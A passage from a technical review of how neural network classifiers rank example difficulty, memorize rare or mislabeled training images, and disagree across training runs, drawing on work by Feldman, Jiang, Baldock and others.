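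Kwok and colleagues then averaged each score over two separate sets of five runs and compared the resulting rankings. Depending on the score, the median change in rank was 3% to 10% of the dataset, or 1,500 to 5,000 places among the 50,000 training images. The 95% interval for the change reached 10% to 40% of the dataset. When they divided the dataset into an easier and a harder half, 5% to 20% of the examples changed halves from one set of runs to the next. Five runs is a realistic number when training large networks, and Kwok and colleagues warn that picking out individual mislabeled examples with so few runs is error-prone.

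Kwok and colleagues also checked whether the scores measure different things. Principal component analysis finds the weighted combination of scores that accounts for the most variation between examples. A single combination, with roughly equal weight on all the scores, accounted for about 85%. They interpret it as a notion of difficulty common to all the scores. However, rankings by this combination changed between sets of runs about as much as rankings by a typical single score.

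This common factor may not extend to memorization, so an example that is hard to learn is not necessarily one that a network has to memorize. Kwok and colleagues computed the scores only for training examples, using the standard training set, and they suspect that difficulty has a second dimension that appears when an example is held out. Consistent with this, Paul and colleagues found that on CIFAR-100, memorization scores, which require training runs without the example, did not correlate with forgetting events, gradient norms or error norms.

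### Why a high correlation leaves individual examples uncertain

Baldock and colleagues call prediction depth highly consistent across seeds, while Kwok and colleagues call rankings from a few runs unreliable. Kwok's main comparison leaves out prediction depth, which might be steadier than the scores it includes. But both findings can be true even of the same score. The gap between the easiest and hardest examples in a dataset is much larger than the variation between runs, so the correlation over the whole dataset can be high even when individual examples change rank.

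A simple calculation, which is not in either paper, shows how much rankings can change even when the correlation between scores is high. If the scores from two sets of runs follow bell curves and have correlation r, the share of examples that fall in the easier half of one ranking and the harder half of the other is arccos(r)/π. The same assumption lets one estimate the median change in rank.

| Correlation between the two sets of scores | Examples that change halves | Median change in rank, as a share of the dataset |
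|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 5% | 2% |
| 0.95 | 10% | 5% |
| 0.90 | 14% | 8% |
| 0.80 | 20% | 11% |

Kwok's figures, with 5% to 20% of examples moving between the easier and harder halves and a median change of 3% to 10%, are about what one would expect from correlations between 0.8 and 0.99. Most researchers would call those correlations strong. They are high enough for discarding the easiest third of a dataset, where a few thousand misplaced examples do little harm, but not for deciding whether a particular photograph is among the hardest.

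Real scores do not exactly follow a bell curve. The 31% of CIFAR-10 images with no forgetting events in any of five runs all tie for easiest, so forgetting counts reliably identify the group but cannot rank the images within it. The score of a hard example can change considerably between runs and still stay well above the scores of easy ones, so the example tends to count as hard across runs.

Training runs may also disagree about an example's label. Baldock and colleagues trained 25 ResNet-18 networks on the full training set of each of several datasets. They used one network to measure each test picture's prediction depth, the layer at which the network settles on its prediction, and checked how often the other 24 agreed on a label. The greater the depth, the less the other networks agreed. Since all 25 had the same training data, the disagreement came from the random choices in training.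 A picture can have a high depth in every run and still get different labels from different runs. Pictures that many runs give the same wrong label can have a low depth, so depth can miss these shared mistakes.

Paul and colleagues found a related difference between easy and hard examples by comparing the weights of different runs. They copied a partly trained network, continued training the copies with different batches, and measured the training error of networks whose weights lay on the straight line between the two finished ones. If the error rises along that line, the copies have reached different solutions, even if both fit the data. On the 1,000 training examples with the lowest error norms, there was no rise even when the copies separated early in training. On the 1,000 with the highest, the rise persisted unless the copies separated much later. The choice of batches thus continues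 to affect how a network fits hard training examples after it has stopped mattering for easy ones. Comparing the runs' final labels on these examples could miss this difference.

### Instability within one run

Scores that need many runs take too much compute for large networks. In *Measuring and Mitigating Local Instability in Deep Neural Networks*, Datta, Nandi and colleagues (2023) tested whether a single run could identify the examples on which different runs disagree. They trained DistilBERT, a small pre-trained language model, 50 times to sort short voice-assistant requests by topic or purpose.

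Label entropy measures how much the predicted label varies between runs. If n_k of N runs predict class k for a request, its entropy is the sum over classes of −(n_k/N) log(n_k/N). It is 0 when every run predicts the same class, even a wrong one, and rises as the predictions spread out. The request "search for gluten free menus" belongs under cooking, but 28 of the 50 runs put it under lists, 18 under takeaway, and only one under cooking. Two of these runs picked at random differ in correctness only about 4% of the time, but they predict different labels about 57% of the time.

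Datta and colleagues then calculated the same entropy within a single run, using the label that the network predicted after each training step. On both of their datasets, the requests whose labels changed most during one run also changed most between runs, and the relation was nearly linear. This is probably because the network's decision boundary lies near these requests, so a small change in the weights can flip the label, whether it comes from another training step or another seed.

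A second experiment supports the link. Datta and colleagues averaged a network's predictions over the later steps of one run and trained a new network on those averages instead of the original labels. On the first dataset, this lowered label entropy between runs by 31.4%, compared with 34.5% when they used averages from 200 separate runs. On the second, the reductions were 26.7% and 31.1%. Averaging over time therefore removed most of the instability that averaging over seeds removed. Both datasets are small, and the networks trained for only five epochs, so the link may be weaker in longer training from random weights.

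Datta and colleagues also found that some held-out requests got low confidence for their official label in every run, with very little variation. They think these requests are probably mislabeled. If so, the result fits the expectation that networks consistently reject a wrong label on an example outside the training set.

### Separating measurement noise from the effect of the seed

A difficulty score can change between two runs because the networks differ or because each measurement is noisy. Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) separated these causes in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* for language models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, a model answers problems, such as mathematics questions, and gets a reward when a program confirms that the answer is right. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same model can solve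 a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Researchers therefore measure a problem's difficulty by sampling several answers and counting the correct ones.

Chakma and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, with five seeds on 1,023 mathematics problems, and counted a problem as hard if the model solved it in at most 10% of attempts. With 32 attempts, that means three solves or fewer. A problem that the model would solve exactly 10% of the time in the long run has about a 60% chance of meeting that threshold, so two evaluations of the same model would classify it differently 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4).

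When one checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights) was evaluated twice on the whole problem set, with 32 attempts per problem, the overlap between the two sets of hard problems was 0.798. This is the number of problems in both sets divided by the number in either. The overlap between models trained with different seeds was 0.751. Disagreement was therefore 0.202 for the same checkpoint and 0.249 for different seeds, so resampling alone reproduced about 81% of the apparent effect of the seed. The remaining fifth is only a rough estimate of the seed's own contribution, because overlaps between sets cannot be neatly divided among separate causes.

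More sampling reduces the noise slowly. Chakma and colleagues estimated that an overlap of 0.80 between two evaluations of the same model takes about 40 attempts per problem, and an overlap of 0.90 takes about 242. They recorded their statistical model's predictions before running two more evaluations, with 40 and 64 attempts, and both results fell within the predicted ranges. The number of attempts needed depends on how many problems lie near the threshold, so these estimates apply only to this model, dataset and definition of "hard".

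Carelessly combining results from several seeds can make this variation worse. Earlier work described certain hard problems as "unlearnable" and excluded any problem that received no reward during training in at least one of five runs. This rule kept 74 of the same 292 candidate problems, while excluding only the problems that received no reward in all five runs kept 228. Single runs kept between 145 and 150, so the choice of rule changed the size of the set far more than the choice of seed did.

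The correction matters less for ε in image classification, because a trained classifier gives a fixed picture the same label every time, apart from rounding, so repeating the evaluation would add almost no disagreement. Randomness in evaluation affects some difficulty scores more. Toneva and colleagues checked CIFAR-10 examples as they came up in training batches, which contained randomly altered copies of the pictures, so some forgetting events probably reflect an unlucky crop rather than a change in the network. Scoring one unchanged network twice on fresh crops would measure how much of the variation in forgetting counts comes from the crops, and only the variation beyond that would count as an effect of training.

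## Retraining with examples left out: memorization and consistency scores

To find out whether a network had to see a particular example to get it right, researchers train some networks with the example and others without it, and compare how often each group classifies it correctly. Repeated runs on the same data do not show this, and neither do difficulty scores.

This comparison also gives "memorize" a narrower meaning than usual. Here, a network memorizes an example only if it would probably get the example wrong without training on it. *What do larger image classifiers memorise?* (Lukasik, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2023) lists six definitions from the literature. Under one of them, a network memorizes its training set whenever it fits every label, so it has memorized a plain photograph of a cat as much as a mislabeled one.

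### Estimating the memorization score

The memorization score m of a training example is a difference between two probabilities, both taken over the random choices of training:

m = P(right after training on the full set) − P(right after training on the full set minus this example).

An example has a memorization score near 1 if networks get it right when they trained on it and wrong when they did not. A typical cat image has a score near 0, because the network learns enough from the other cats to get it right anyway. Feldman defined the score in a theoretical paper, which argues that a network may need to memorize rare examples to reach the best accuracy. Feldman and Zhang (2020) then measured it on real images in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*.

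Following the definition literally would take far too many runs. Leaving out one example at a time, with about 100 runs for each, comes to 5 million runs for a training set of 50,000 pictures. Feldman and Zhang used random subsets instead:

1. Draw a random 70% of the training set.
2. Train a network on that subset from new starting weights.
3. Repeat both steps thousands of times. They trained 4,000 networks on MNIST, 4,000 on CIFAR-100 and 2,000 on ImageNet.
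4. For each example, divide the networks into those that trained on it and those that did not, and subtract the second group's accuracy on the example from the first group's.

Of 4,000 networks, about 2,800 trained on any given picture and 1,200 did not. If all 2,800 label a picture of an ostrich correctly and 360 of the 1,200 do, the picture's memorization score is 1 − 0.30 = 0.70. The method takes less computation because every network contributes to the score of every example. With 1,200 networks, the chance error in the held-out accuracy is at most about 0.014. Lukasik and colleagues trained only 400 networks per setting so that they could cover more settings. That leaves about 120 networks that did not train on any given example, and a chance error of up to 0.046.

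Larger subsets are closer to the full training set, but they leave fewer networks that have not seen each example. Networks trained on 70% of CIFAR-100 had a test accuracy of 72.3%, compared with 75.9% for a network trained on all of it, so the estimated scores are probably a little higher than the literal definition would give.

Feldman and Zhang also tried training one network on all of CIFAR-100, keeping its internal representation of each picture, and retraining only the last layer on each subset, which was 720 times faster. Only 38 training pictures then had a score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they trained complete networks. The first network had trained on every picture, including those later left out, and its representation had apparently already placed the memorized pictures near others with the same label. A run therefore counts as held-out for an example only if no part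 of its training used that example.

### The consistency score

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models*, measured only held-out accuracy, but at many training set sizes. An example's consistency profile is a curve of the chance, at each size, that a network gets the example right after training on a random subset of that size without it. The curve for a plain chair is high even at small sizes, since almost any small subset contains similar chairs. The curve for an iron throne labeled "chair" may stay low even at large sizes. The consistency score, or C-score, is the average height of the curve.

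Computing the profile exactly for CIFAR-10 would require training more than 2 trillion networks. Jiang and colleagues therefore sampled subset sizes from 10% to 90% of the training set, trained 2,000 networks at each size, and tested each network on all the examples its subset had left out. Doing the same for ImageNet would have taken too much compute, so they trained 2,000 networks at a single size, 70%.

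When networks train on 70% of the data, held-out accuracy is the quantity that Feldman and Zhang subtract in the last step of computing the memorization score m. If every network gets the example right after training on it, the C-score at that size is 1 − m, so a low C-score means that networks can fit the example only by memorizing it.

The profile shows that the examples on which runs disagree change with the amount of training data, which a single number hides. Suppose networks classify a held-out picture correctly 20% of the time when they train on a tenth of the data, 50% of the time on four tenths, and 95% of the time on nine tenths. Two runs trained on the same amount of data would then differ in correctness on that picture with probability 0.32, 0.50 and 0.095, respectively. Jiang and colleagues found a similar effect in their rankings. With very small or very large subsets, many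 examples bunch together near the bottom or the top. Harder datasets need more pictures before their examples spread out, so the subset size that best reproduced the overall ranking was 10% of the data for MNIST, 30% for CIFAR-10 and 40% to 50% for CIFAR-100.

Networks rarely got the lowest-ranked pictures right, even after training on 90% of the data, and on some they did worse than random guessing. Jiang and colleagues described samples of these pictures as possibly mislabeled, ambiguous, or atypical in form, such as a forest on fire or a bottle lying on its side. They note that training on more data makes networks more likely to give the wrong answer on the ambiguous ones, because the networks learn the general pattern more firmly and these pictures depart from it.

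It is less clear whether a score from ordinary training can replace this retraining. Jiang and colleagues averaged the probability that a network assigns to the correct label over the course of training, and on CIFAR-10 the rank correlation between this average and the C-score reached about 0.9. Paul and colleagues reported no correlation between memorization scores and difficulty scores on CIFAR-100. The two results seem to conflict, but they involve different datasets and different scores, since the C-score averages over small training sets as well as large ones. Lukasik and colleagues found that scores from ordinary training miss how memorization changes with model size. Such a score may therefore be good enough to rank pictures roughly, but supporting a claim about memorization still requires runs that left the picture out.

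### Which examples networks memorize, and what they gain

Feldman and Zhang found that networks memorize a large part of the harder datasets. With ResNet-50, 18,099 of the 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images (36%) had a memorization score above 0.25, and about 32% of ImageNet training images had a score of at least 0.3. Xu and colleagues put the CIFAR-100 share at around 40%, using a threshold of 0.15. Memorization mattered much less in MNIST, where digits vary little and every class has thousands of examples. Images with scores near 0 were clearly typical, while those with scores near 1 were a mixture of atypical, highly ambiguous and mislabeled images, like the hardest examples by other scores.

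To test whether memorizing is useful, Feldman and Zhang retrained networks without the memorized pictures. Removing the 32% of ImageNet with memorization scores of at least 0.3 lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random pictures lowered it by about 2.6. They suggest that most random pictures are easy and that removing a few of them does not hurt a network. The 0.8-point gap is modest and comes from five training runs per setting. It may understate the value of atypical pictures, because the removed group also included mislabeled ones, which are more likely to do harm.

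An experiment by Jiang and colleagues on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, supports this reading. As they removed the pictures with the lowest C-scores, accuracy rose at first, then fell after they had removed about 10,000. They explain that mislabeled pictures mostly rank lowest, followed by rare but correctly labeled ones. On CIFAR-10, which has fewer labeling mistakes, removing low-ranked pictures was no better than removing random ones.

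Feldman and Zhang also traced the benefit to individual pictures. The influence of a training picture on a test picture is the average accuracy on the test picture of networks trained with the training picture, minus that of networks trained without it. Both accuracies come from the same 2,000 or 4,000 networks. Feldman and Zhang kept the pairs in which both pictures had the same label, the training picture had a memorization score of at least 0.25, and its influence on the test picture was at least 0.15.

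| Dataset | Networks | High-influence pairs | Test pictures in these pairs | Share of the test set | Test pictures with only one influential training picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4,000 | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 4,000 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 2,000 | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

In most of the pairs, the two images look alike. Pairs with influence above 0.4 are nearly always near-duplicates or photographs from the same session, which are common in CIFAR-100. More than 80% of the pairs have lower influence, and their images are usually similar but not from the same session. The selection is also fairly repeatable. When Feldman and Zhang ran it twice on CIFAR-100, training 2,000 separate networks each time, they found 1,095 and 1,062 pairs, and about 82% of each list appeared in the other.

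They then trained 100 networks on CIFAR-100 without the training pictures in these pairs, at most 1,015 of 50,000. Average test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 influenced test pictures it fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall. So the main benefit of memorizing one of these pictures is that the network gets one or two similar test pictures right.

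Different architectures memorize largely the same examples. On CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang compared ResNet-50 with ResNet-18, Inception and DenseNet, using 2,000 networks of each, and found that the memorized examples and the high-influence pairs were very similar across architectures. The more two architectures differed in accuracy, the more their scores differed. Two independent sets of ResNet-50 networks gave almost identical memorization scores, as expected for a score averaged over thousands of seeds.

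On CIFAR-10, Jiang and colleagues found rank correlations above 0.91 between C-scores from Inception and those from three other convolutional networks. The bell-curve estimate used for difficulty scores implies that, even at a correlation of about 0.91, roughly one picture in seven is in the easier half for one network and the harder half for the other.

### From a memorization score to a rate of disagreement

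Suppose that networks always get an example right after training on it. Its held-out accuracy is then 1 − m, and its held-out error rate ε is m. Putting this into the formula for correctness disagreement, 2ε(1−ε), gives the chance that two held-out runs differ in correctness on the example:

2m(1−m).

The rate at which held-out runs differ in correctness is 0 at m = 0, where every held-out run is right. It peaks at 0.5 when m = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at m = 1, where every held-out run is wrong. Held-out runs therefore do not differ in correctness on the examples that networks memorize most completely.

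Two runs can also differ in whether they trained on the example. If both did, both are right. If only one did, that run is right and the other is wrong with probability m, so they disagree with probability m. The last column of the table combines the three cases for two runs trained on separate random 70% subsets. A given example is in both subsets 49% of the time, in neither 9% of the time, and in exactly one 42% of the time.

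| Memorization score m | Both runs trained on the example | Neither run did | Exactly one run did | Two runs on separate 70% subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.42 |

Runs therefore disagree on memorized examples when they are trained on different data, but not when they are trained on the same data, whether or not that data includes the examples. The disagreement is largest for the most strongly memorized examples.

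Runs trained without the plain cat image labeled "dog" nearly all predict "cat", which counts as wrong, while runs trained on it predict "dog". Its memorization score is therefore close to 1. Two runs disagree on it almost every time if only one of them trained on it, and rarely if both or neither did.

Scores near 0.5 produce the most disagreement between held-out runs, but they seem to be relatively uncommon. Lukasik and colleagues found that most scores lie close to 0 or 1, and that this pattern is stronger in larger networks. A rough calculation is consistent with this. The CIFAR-100 networks trained on 70% of the data were wrong on about 28% of the test pictures. If the training pictures are about as hard when held out, the average memorization score m is about 0.28, and the average correctness disagreement, 2m(1−m), is at most 2 × 0.28 × 0.72, or about 0.40. It would reach 0.40 only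 if every picture had the same score, and it would be 0 if every score were exactly 0 or 1. Bhojanapalli's label counts for a CIFAR-100 network of similar accuracy imply a correctness disagreement of 16.7% on test pictures, less than half the maximum, though this was a different network and its runs all shared the same training data.

The formula holds only when in-sample accuracy is 1. Most networks reach this on small datasets, but the MobileNets that Lukasik and colleagues trained on ImageNet never reached 100% accuracy on their training pictures. If in-sample accuracy is a, held-out accuracy is a − m. With a = 0.9 and m = 0.5, runs trained without the picture are right 40% of the time, and two of them differ in correctness with probability 0.48. Two runs that both trained on the picture still differ with probability 0.18.

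### When every held-out run is wrong

If an example has a memorization score of 1, runs trained without it never predict its dataset label, but they can still disagree with each other. They might all call the mislabeled cat a cat, while for a forest on fire one run might predict "mountain" and another "cloud". If their predictions were spread evenly over five other classes, two runs would give different labels 80% of the time, although 2m(1−m) is 0.

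Baldock and colleagues measured this missing part with the consensus-consistency score, the share of held-out networks that give the most common prediction for a picture, whatever its official label. For the mislabeled cat, the C-score is near 0 and the consensus score is near 1, while for the scattered forest both are low.

The consensus score c is the share of runs that predict the most common class. When c is at least one half, the probability that two runs give different labels is between 2c(1−c) and 1 − c². The lower value applies when all the other runs predict the same second class, and the probability approaches the upper value as their predictions spread over more classes. The range is 0.18 to 0.19 at c = 0.9 and 0.50 to 0.75 at c = 0.5.

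The low C-scores that Jiang and colleagues measured do not by themselves show that networks agree with each other. Accuracy below chance shows that networks avoid the official label, but their predictions could still be scattered over the other classes. Distinguishing agreement on a wrong class from scatter requires looking at the predictions themselves, and Baldock and colleagues found both patterns in their experiments.

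The same group compared how deep in the network a prediction settles when a picture is held out of training with how deep it settles when the picture is in the training set. This let them separate hard examples that look mislabeled, examples that are easy only once the network has seen their label, and examples that stay ambiguous either way. A memorization score alone can't distinguish these cases, because it depends only on whether the prediction matches the label.

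### How much of the disagreement comes from the data

In the subsampling experiments, each network is trained on its own subset of the data with its own seed. The formula 2m(1−m) therefore gives the disagreement between two runs that differ in both subset and seed. The disagreement of interest, between runs that differ only in seed, can be at most this large and may be far smaller.

Suppose a CIFAR-100 picture has one near-duplicate in the training set, and networks trained without the picture classify it correctly exactly when their subset contains the duplicate. A 70% subset contains the duplicate 70% of the time, so the picture's memorization score is 0.3 and the formula gives a disagreement rate of 0.42. But two runs on the same subset always agree about this picture, whatever their seeds, because either both were trained on the duplicate or neither was. The high-influence pairs suggest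 that roughly similar cases exist, although few of the measured influences come close to that strength.

In general, let e be the picture's error rate among runs that share one subset. Its average over subsets is m. Two runs that share a subset differ in correctness with probability 2e(1−e), and the average of this over subsets is

2m(1−m) − 2Var(e),

where Var(e) is the variance of e from one subset to another. The correction is 0 if every subset gives the same error rate, and it cancels the whole first term if each subset makes the runs all right or all wrong. Feldman and Zhang and Jiang and colleagues trained one network per subset, which is the cheapest way to estimate m but doesn't allow an estimate of Var(e). Two seeds per subset would be enough to separate the two parts on average.

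*Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* provides some evidence from chemistry on their relative size. Its classifiers are small networks that predict yes-or-no properties of molecules and materials, such as whether a compound crosses from the blood into the brain. The nine main training sets hold between 304 and 4,658 examples. Because there are only two possible answers, two runs that are both wrong give the same label, so label disagreement and correctness disagreement are the same.

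Each run trained on a bootstrap, a sample drawn with replacement that is the same size as the original training set. A bootstrap contains about 63% of the original examples, and two bootstraps share about 40% of the original examples. Pairs of runs on different bootstraps differed in accuracy by only 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points on average, but they disagreed on 8.0% to 21.8% of the test examples.

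To test whether the seed drives these flips, the experimenters averaged five networks trained on the same bootstrap from different starting weights, and compared this average with a second one built from another bootstrap. On eight of the nine datasets, disagreement changed by 0.6 percentage points or less. On the ninth, which covers the heat stability of porous materials, it fell from 21.8% to 17.2%. When each average instead combined networks trained on five different bootstraps, disagreement fell by 40% to 54% on every dataset.

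In Summers and Dinneen's CIFAR-10 experiment, the runs used the same training data and differed only in seed, and averaging five runs removed more than half of the disagreement. In the chemistry experiments, the training data also differed, and the seed seems to have contributed little to the flips on most datasets. This estimate is indirect because the two predictors in each comparison always trained on different samples.

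The seed's share may be larger for image classifiers, which have far more data. The chemistry results support this only slightly, because disagreement fell slowly as data was added. On one dataset of drug candidates, runs disagreed on 18.2% of test molecules with a training pool of 200 molecules, 14.9% with 800 and 16.1% with 968. Even the largest of these pools was far smaller than CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images.

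The 30% of test examples with the most disagreement accounted for 58% to 100% of all flips, depending on the dataset. On the three datasets with the most uneven classes, predictions for the rarer class were two to four times as unstable as those for the common one. In one dataset, where 78% of the molecules can cross the blood-brain barrier, runs disagreed on 18.0% of the molecules that cannot cross it and 5.2% of those that can. This is direct evidence that retraining changes predictions most where there are few similar training examples, although the comparison mixes the effects of seed and data, and belonging to a rare class is not the same as being atypical within a class.

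## Theory: why rare examples are memorized and when disagreement equals error

Networks memorize a large share of CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and they are less accurate when trained without the memorized images. One theoretical argument explains why an accurate learner has to fit examples it cannot predict from the rest of its data, and another explains how often separately trained networks should disagree on new inputs.

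### The cost of ignoring an example seen once

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) models each class as a mixture of subpopulations. The class "bird" might contain perched finches, gulls in flight and ostriches. A few subpopulations are common, and many are rare. In the simplest version, every subpopulation is a single point with one correct label. The learner receives n labeled examples drawn at random. It does not know how common each subpopulation is, and for many of them it cannot infer the label without seeing an example.

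Some subpopulations appear exactly once among the n examples, and Feldman calls these examples singletons. The benefit of fitting a singleton is the share of future inputs that come from its subpopulation. If that share is around 1/n, the example is atypical but useful. If the share is far smaller, the example is an outlier, and fitting it gains almost nothing. A single example does not reveal which of the two it is, so the learner can only go by the average frequency of subpopulations that appear once:

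τ₁ = E[α²(1−α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1−α)ⁿ⁻¹].

Here α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation, and E is the average over the possible frequencies. A subpopulation appears exactly once in n draws with probability proportional to α(1−α)ⁿ⁻¹, so the formula weights each frequency by that probability. Feldman proves that a learner's expected test error is at least the lowest achievable error plus τ₁ for every singleton it fails to fit.

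In one of Feldman's example populations, half of the data comes from subpopulations with frequency 1/n and half from subpopulations with frequency 1/n². The numbers below show the effect for n = 1,000.

| Kind of subpopulation | How many exist | Share of the data, each | Expected number of singletons | Test error from getting one wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atypical | 500 | 0.1% | 184 | 0.1 points |
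| Outlier | 500,000 | 0.0001% | 500 | 0.0001 points |

The training set contains about 684 singletons, of which 27% are atypical. If the learner can't distinguish atypical examples from outliers and gets 500 singletons wrong, it loses about 13 percentage points of test accuracy. If it could identify the 500 outliers and ignore only those, it would lose 0.05 points. Because it can't, it has to memorize the outliers along with the useful examples to avoid the larger loss.

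Feldman also works out a more realistic case, a Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are singletons, and each one that the learner fails to fit adds about 0.47/n to the error. If there are ten equally common classes, a learner that guesses the singletons' labels gets nine in ten wrong, which adds about 7 percentage points. The best possible error in this case is about 15%.

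### What the argument assumes

The argument holds only if many subpopulations have frequencies close to 1/n. Suppose 25 subpopulations of 2% each replace the 500 atypical ones in the example. The learner sees each of the 25 about 20 times and almost never just once. Nearly all of its singletons are outliers, and it loses only 0.05 points by ignoring them all. Feldman proves a general version of this result, so how much a learner loses by not memorizing depends on the shape of the tail, and a large number of rare examples does not by itself make the loss large.

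Whether real datasets have such a tail is partly an empirical question. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, says that low-frequency subpopulations must make up a large enough share of the dataset for the theory to apply, giving 5% to 10% as an example, and that it is unclear whether the theory extends to more typical datasets. The most direct evidence is the high-influence pairs of training and test examples that Feldman and Zhang later found. These pairs involve a much larger share of the test set in CIFAR-100 than in ImageNet or MNIST, so the benefit of memorization seems to vary a lot between datasets.

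When labels in the model can be wrong, the extra error from not fitting a singleton is proportional to the margin by which its given label is more likely than any other. If random labels replace 20% of the correct ones, the margin is still at least 0.8, and the learner should fit every singleton, including the mislabeled ones. Feldman notes that memorizing a mislabeled typical example, such as an ordinary cat labeled "dog", is unnecessary and can be harmful, because the many other cats in the training set reveal the correct label. The theory therefore explains why networks fit wrong labels on rare examples, but not on typical ones.

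A high memorization score also does not show which tail examples are worth memorizing. *SoK* (2023), another survey, notes that networks probably memorize all samples from the tail, though only some of them help with any test example. Ambiguous examples fall outside the basic theory, which assumes that each subpopulation has one label and that subpopulations do not overlap. Feldman expects the main idea to hold when they do overlap, but describes the analysis as much messier.

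Differentially private training offers indirect evidence that memorization improves accuracy. It limits how much any single example can change the trained network, which prevents the network from memorizing individual labels. Feldman cites private networks that reached 98% accuracy on MNIST and 82.7% on SVHN, compared with 99.2% and 92.8% for the same models trained without privacy. The limit may also make common patterns harder to learn, so the lack of memorization probably does not explain the whole drop in accuracy.

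### Fitting a label leaves nearby predictions open

A learner could in principle output "bird" for one training photograph of an ostrich without changing any other prediction. Its test error would stay the same, because a new ostrich photograph is never identical to the training one. Feldman therefore adds an assumption called coupling, which requires a learner's predictions across a subpopulation to resemble its prediction on the training example from that subpopulation. The strength of coupling, λ, runs from 0 to 1, and not fitting a singleton then increases expected test error by λτ₁. Feldman proves strong coupling for nearest-neighbor classifiers when subpopulations are well separated, and for certain linear classifiers when the inputs have many more dimensions than there are examples. The argument for coupling in neural networks relies on their resemblance to these two methods.

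Coupling also limits disagreement, though Feldman does not point this out. If every run fits the training ostrich, a run labels other ostriches correctly at least a fraction λ of the time on average. When λ is at least one half, two runs can differ in correctness on at most 2λ(1−λ) of the subpopulation. The limit is 9.5% for λ = 0.95 and 50% for λ = 0.5. Feldman does not estimate λ for real networks. In Feldman and Zhang's experiments, adding one training picture usually raised accuracy on its partner test picture by less than 0.4, which suggests that coupling is often partial and that runs can still differ.

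Coupling does not constrain predictions on subpopulations missing from the training data, which supply about 68% of future inputs in the example with n = 1,000. If there are two equally likely labels, any guess on these inputs is as good as any other, and the lowest achievable error is about 34%. If all runs use the same default label for unseen subpopulations, they never disagree. If each run instead guesses at random for each unseen subpopulation, two runs disagree on about 34% of future inputs. Both strategies achieve the lowest possible error and memorize the same examples, so the need to memorize does not determine how much runs disagree.

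### Why calibrated runs disagree as often as they err

In 2020, Preetum Nakkiran and Yamini Bansal reported that two networks trained on separate datasets disagree on about as many test inputs as either one gets wrong. That is surprising, because accuracy alone does not determine how often two networks disagree. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, found that the two rates are also close when the networks share their training data and differ only in seed. (This is not the group that introduced the consistency score.)

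They explain the match by calibration across runs. Suppose there are two labels, 0 and 1, and let q be the fraction of runs that predict 1 for a given input. Take all test inputs with the same q.

1. Two independent runs disagree on one of these inputs if the first predicts 1 and the second 0, or the reverse. The probability is q(1−q) + (1−q)q = 2q(1−q).
2. Calibration means that a fraction q of these inputs have the true label 1. A run gets each of those wrong with probability 1−q. The other inputs, a fraction 1−q, have the true label 0, and a run gets each of those wrong with probability q. The expected error rate is q(1−q) + (1−q)q = 2q(1−q).

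The two rates are equal for every value of q, so they are equal over the whole test set. Within each group, the true labels are distributed like the predictions of another run, so a run disagrees with the true labels as often as it disagrees with another run.

The same reasoning works for more than two classes. If a fraction q_k of runs predict class k, two runs disagree with probability Σ q_k(1−q_k), and calibration makes the average error equal to the average disagreement. The runs only need to be calibrated on average over the classes, not for each class separately.

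The equality between disagreement and error holds for groups of inputs but usually fails for individual ones. Suppose 70% of runs predict 1 for each of ten pictures, and seven of the ten are 1s. Two runs disagree on each picture with probability 0.42. The error rate is 0.3 on the seven 1s and 0.7 on the three 0s. Expected errors and expected disagreements both add up to 4.2, but the two rates differ on every picture. With two classes, disagreement is higher than error on pictures that most runs get right and lower on pictures that most runs get wrong.

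Nakkiran and Bansal found that disagreement was higher than error on a significant fraction of inputs and lower on another. This doesn't fit a simpler explanation they had considered, in which every run gets the easy inputs right and guesses at random on the hard ones, because error and disagreement would then match on each input.

*It's an Alignment, Not a Trade-off* (2023) derives the same equality from bias and variance. The average squared error of the runs is the sum of bias, which is the error of their average prediction, and variance, which is the scatter of single runs around that average. The disagreement rate equals the variance, and the test error is half the sum of bias and variance. Disagreement therefore equals test error when bias and variance are equal, as they are under calibration.

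### How closely real networks match

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-18 networks per setting on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, varying one source of randomness at a time. The first three rows of the table come from that experiment. The other rows compare test error with the label disagreement that Bhojanapalli and colleagues, and Summers and Dinneen, measured between runs on the same data.

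| Experiment | Test error | Label disagreement | Disagreement ÷ error (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10,000 pictures, different starting weights | 33.7% | 30.7% | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-10, 10,000 pictures, different data order | 33.5% | 30.2% | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10, 10,000 pictures, different training data | 34.1% | 35.4% | 1.04 |
| CIFAR-10 (Bhojanapalli and colleagues) | 6.0% | 5.7% | 0.95 |
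| SVHN (Bhojanapalli and colleagues) | 12.8% | 14.3% | 1.12 |
| CIFAR-100 (Bhojanapalli and colleagues) | 26.7% | 26.8% | 1.00 |
| ImageNet (Bhojanapalli and colleagues) | 24.0% | 15.2% | 0.63 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 (Summers and Dinneen) | 28.1% | 20.7% | 0.74 |
| iNaturalist (Bhojanapalli and colleagues) | 39.0% | 27.0% | 0.69 |

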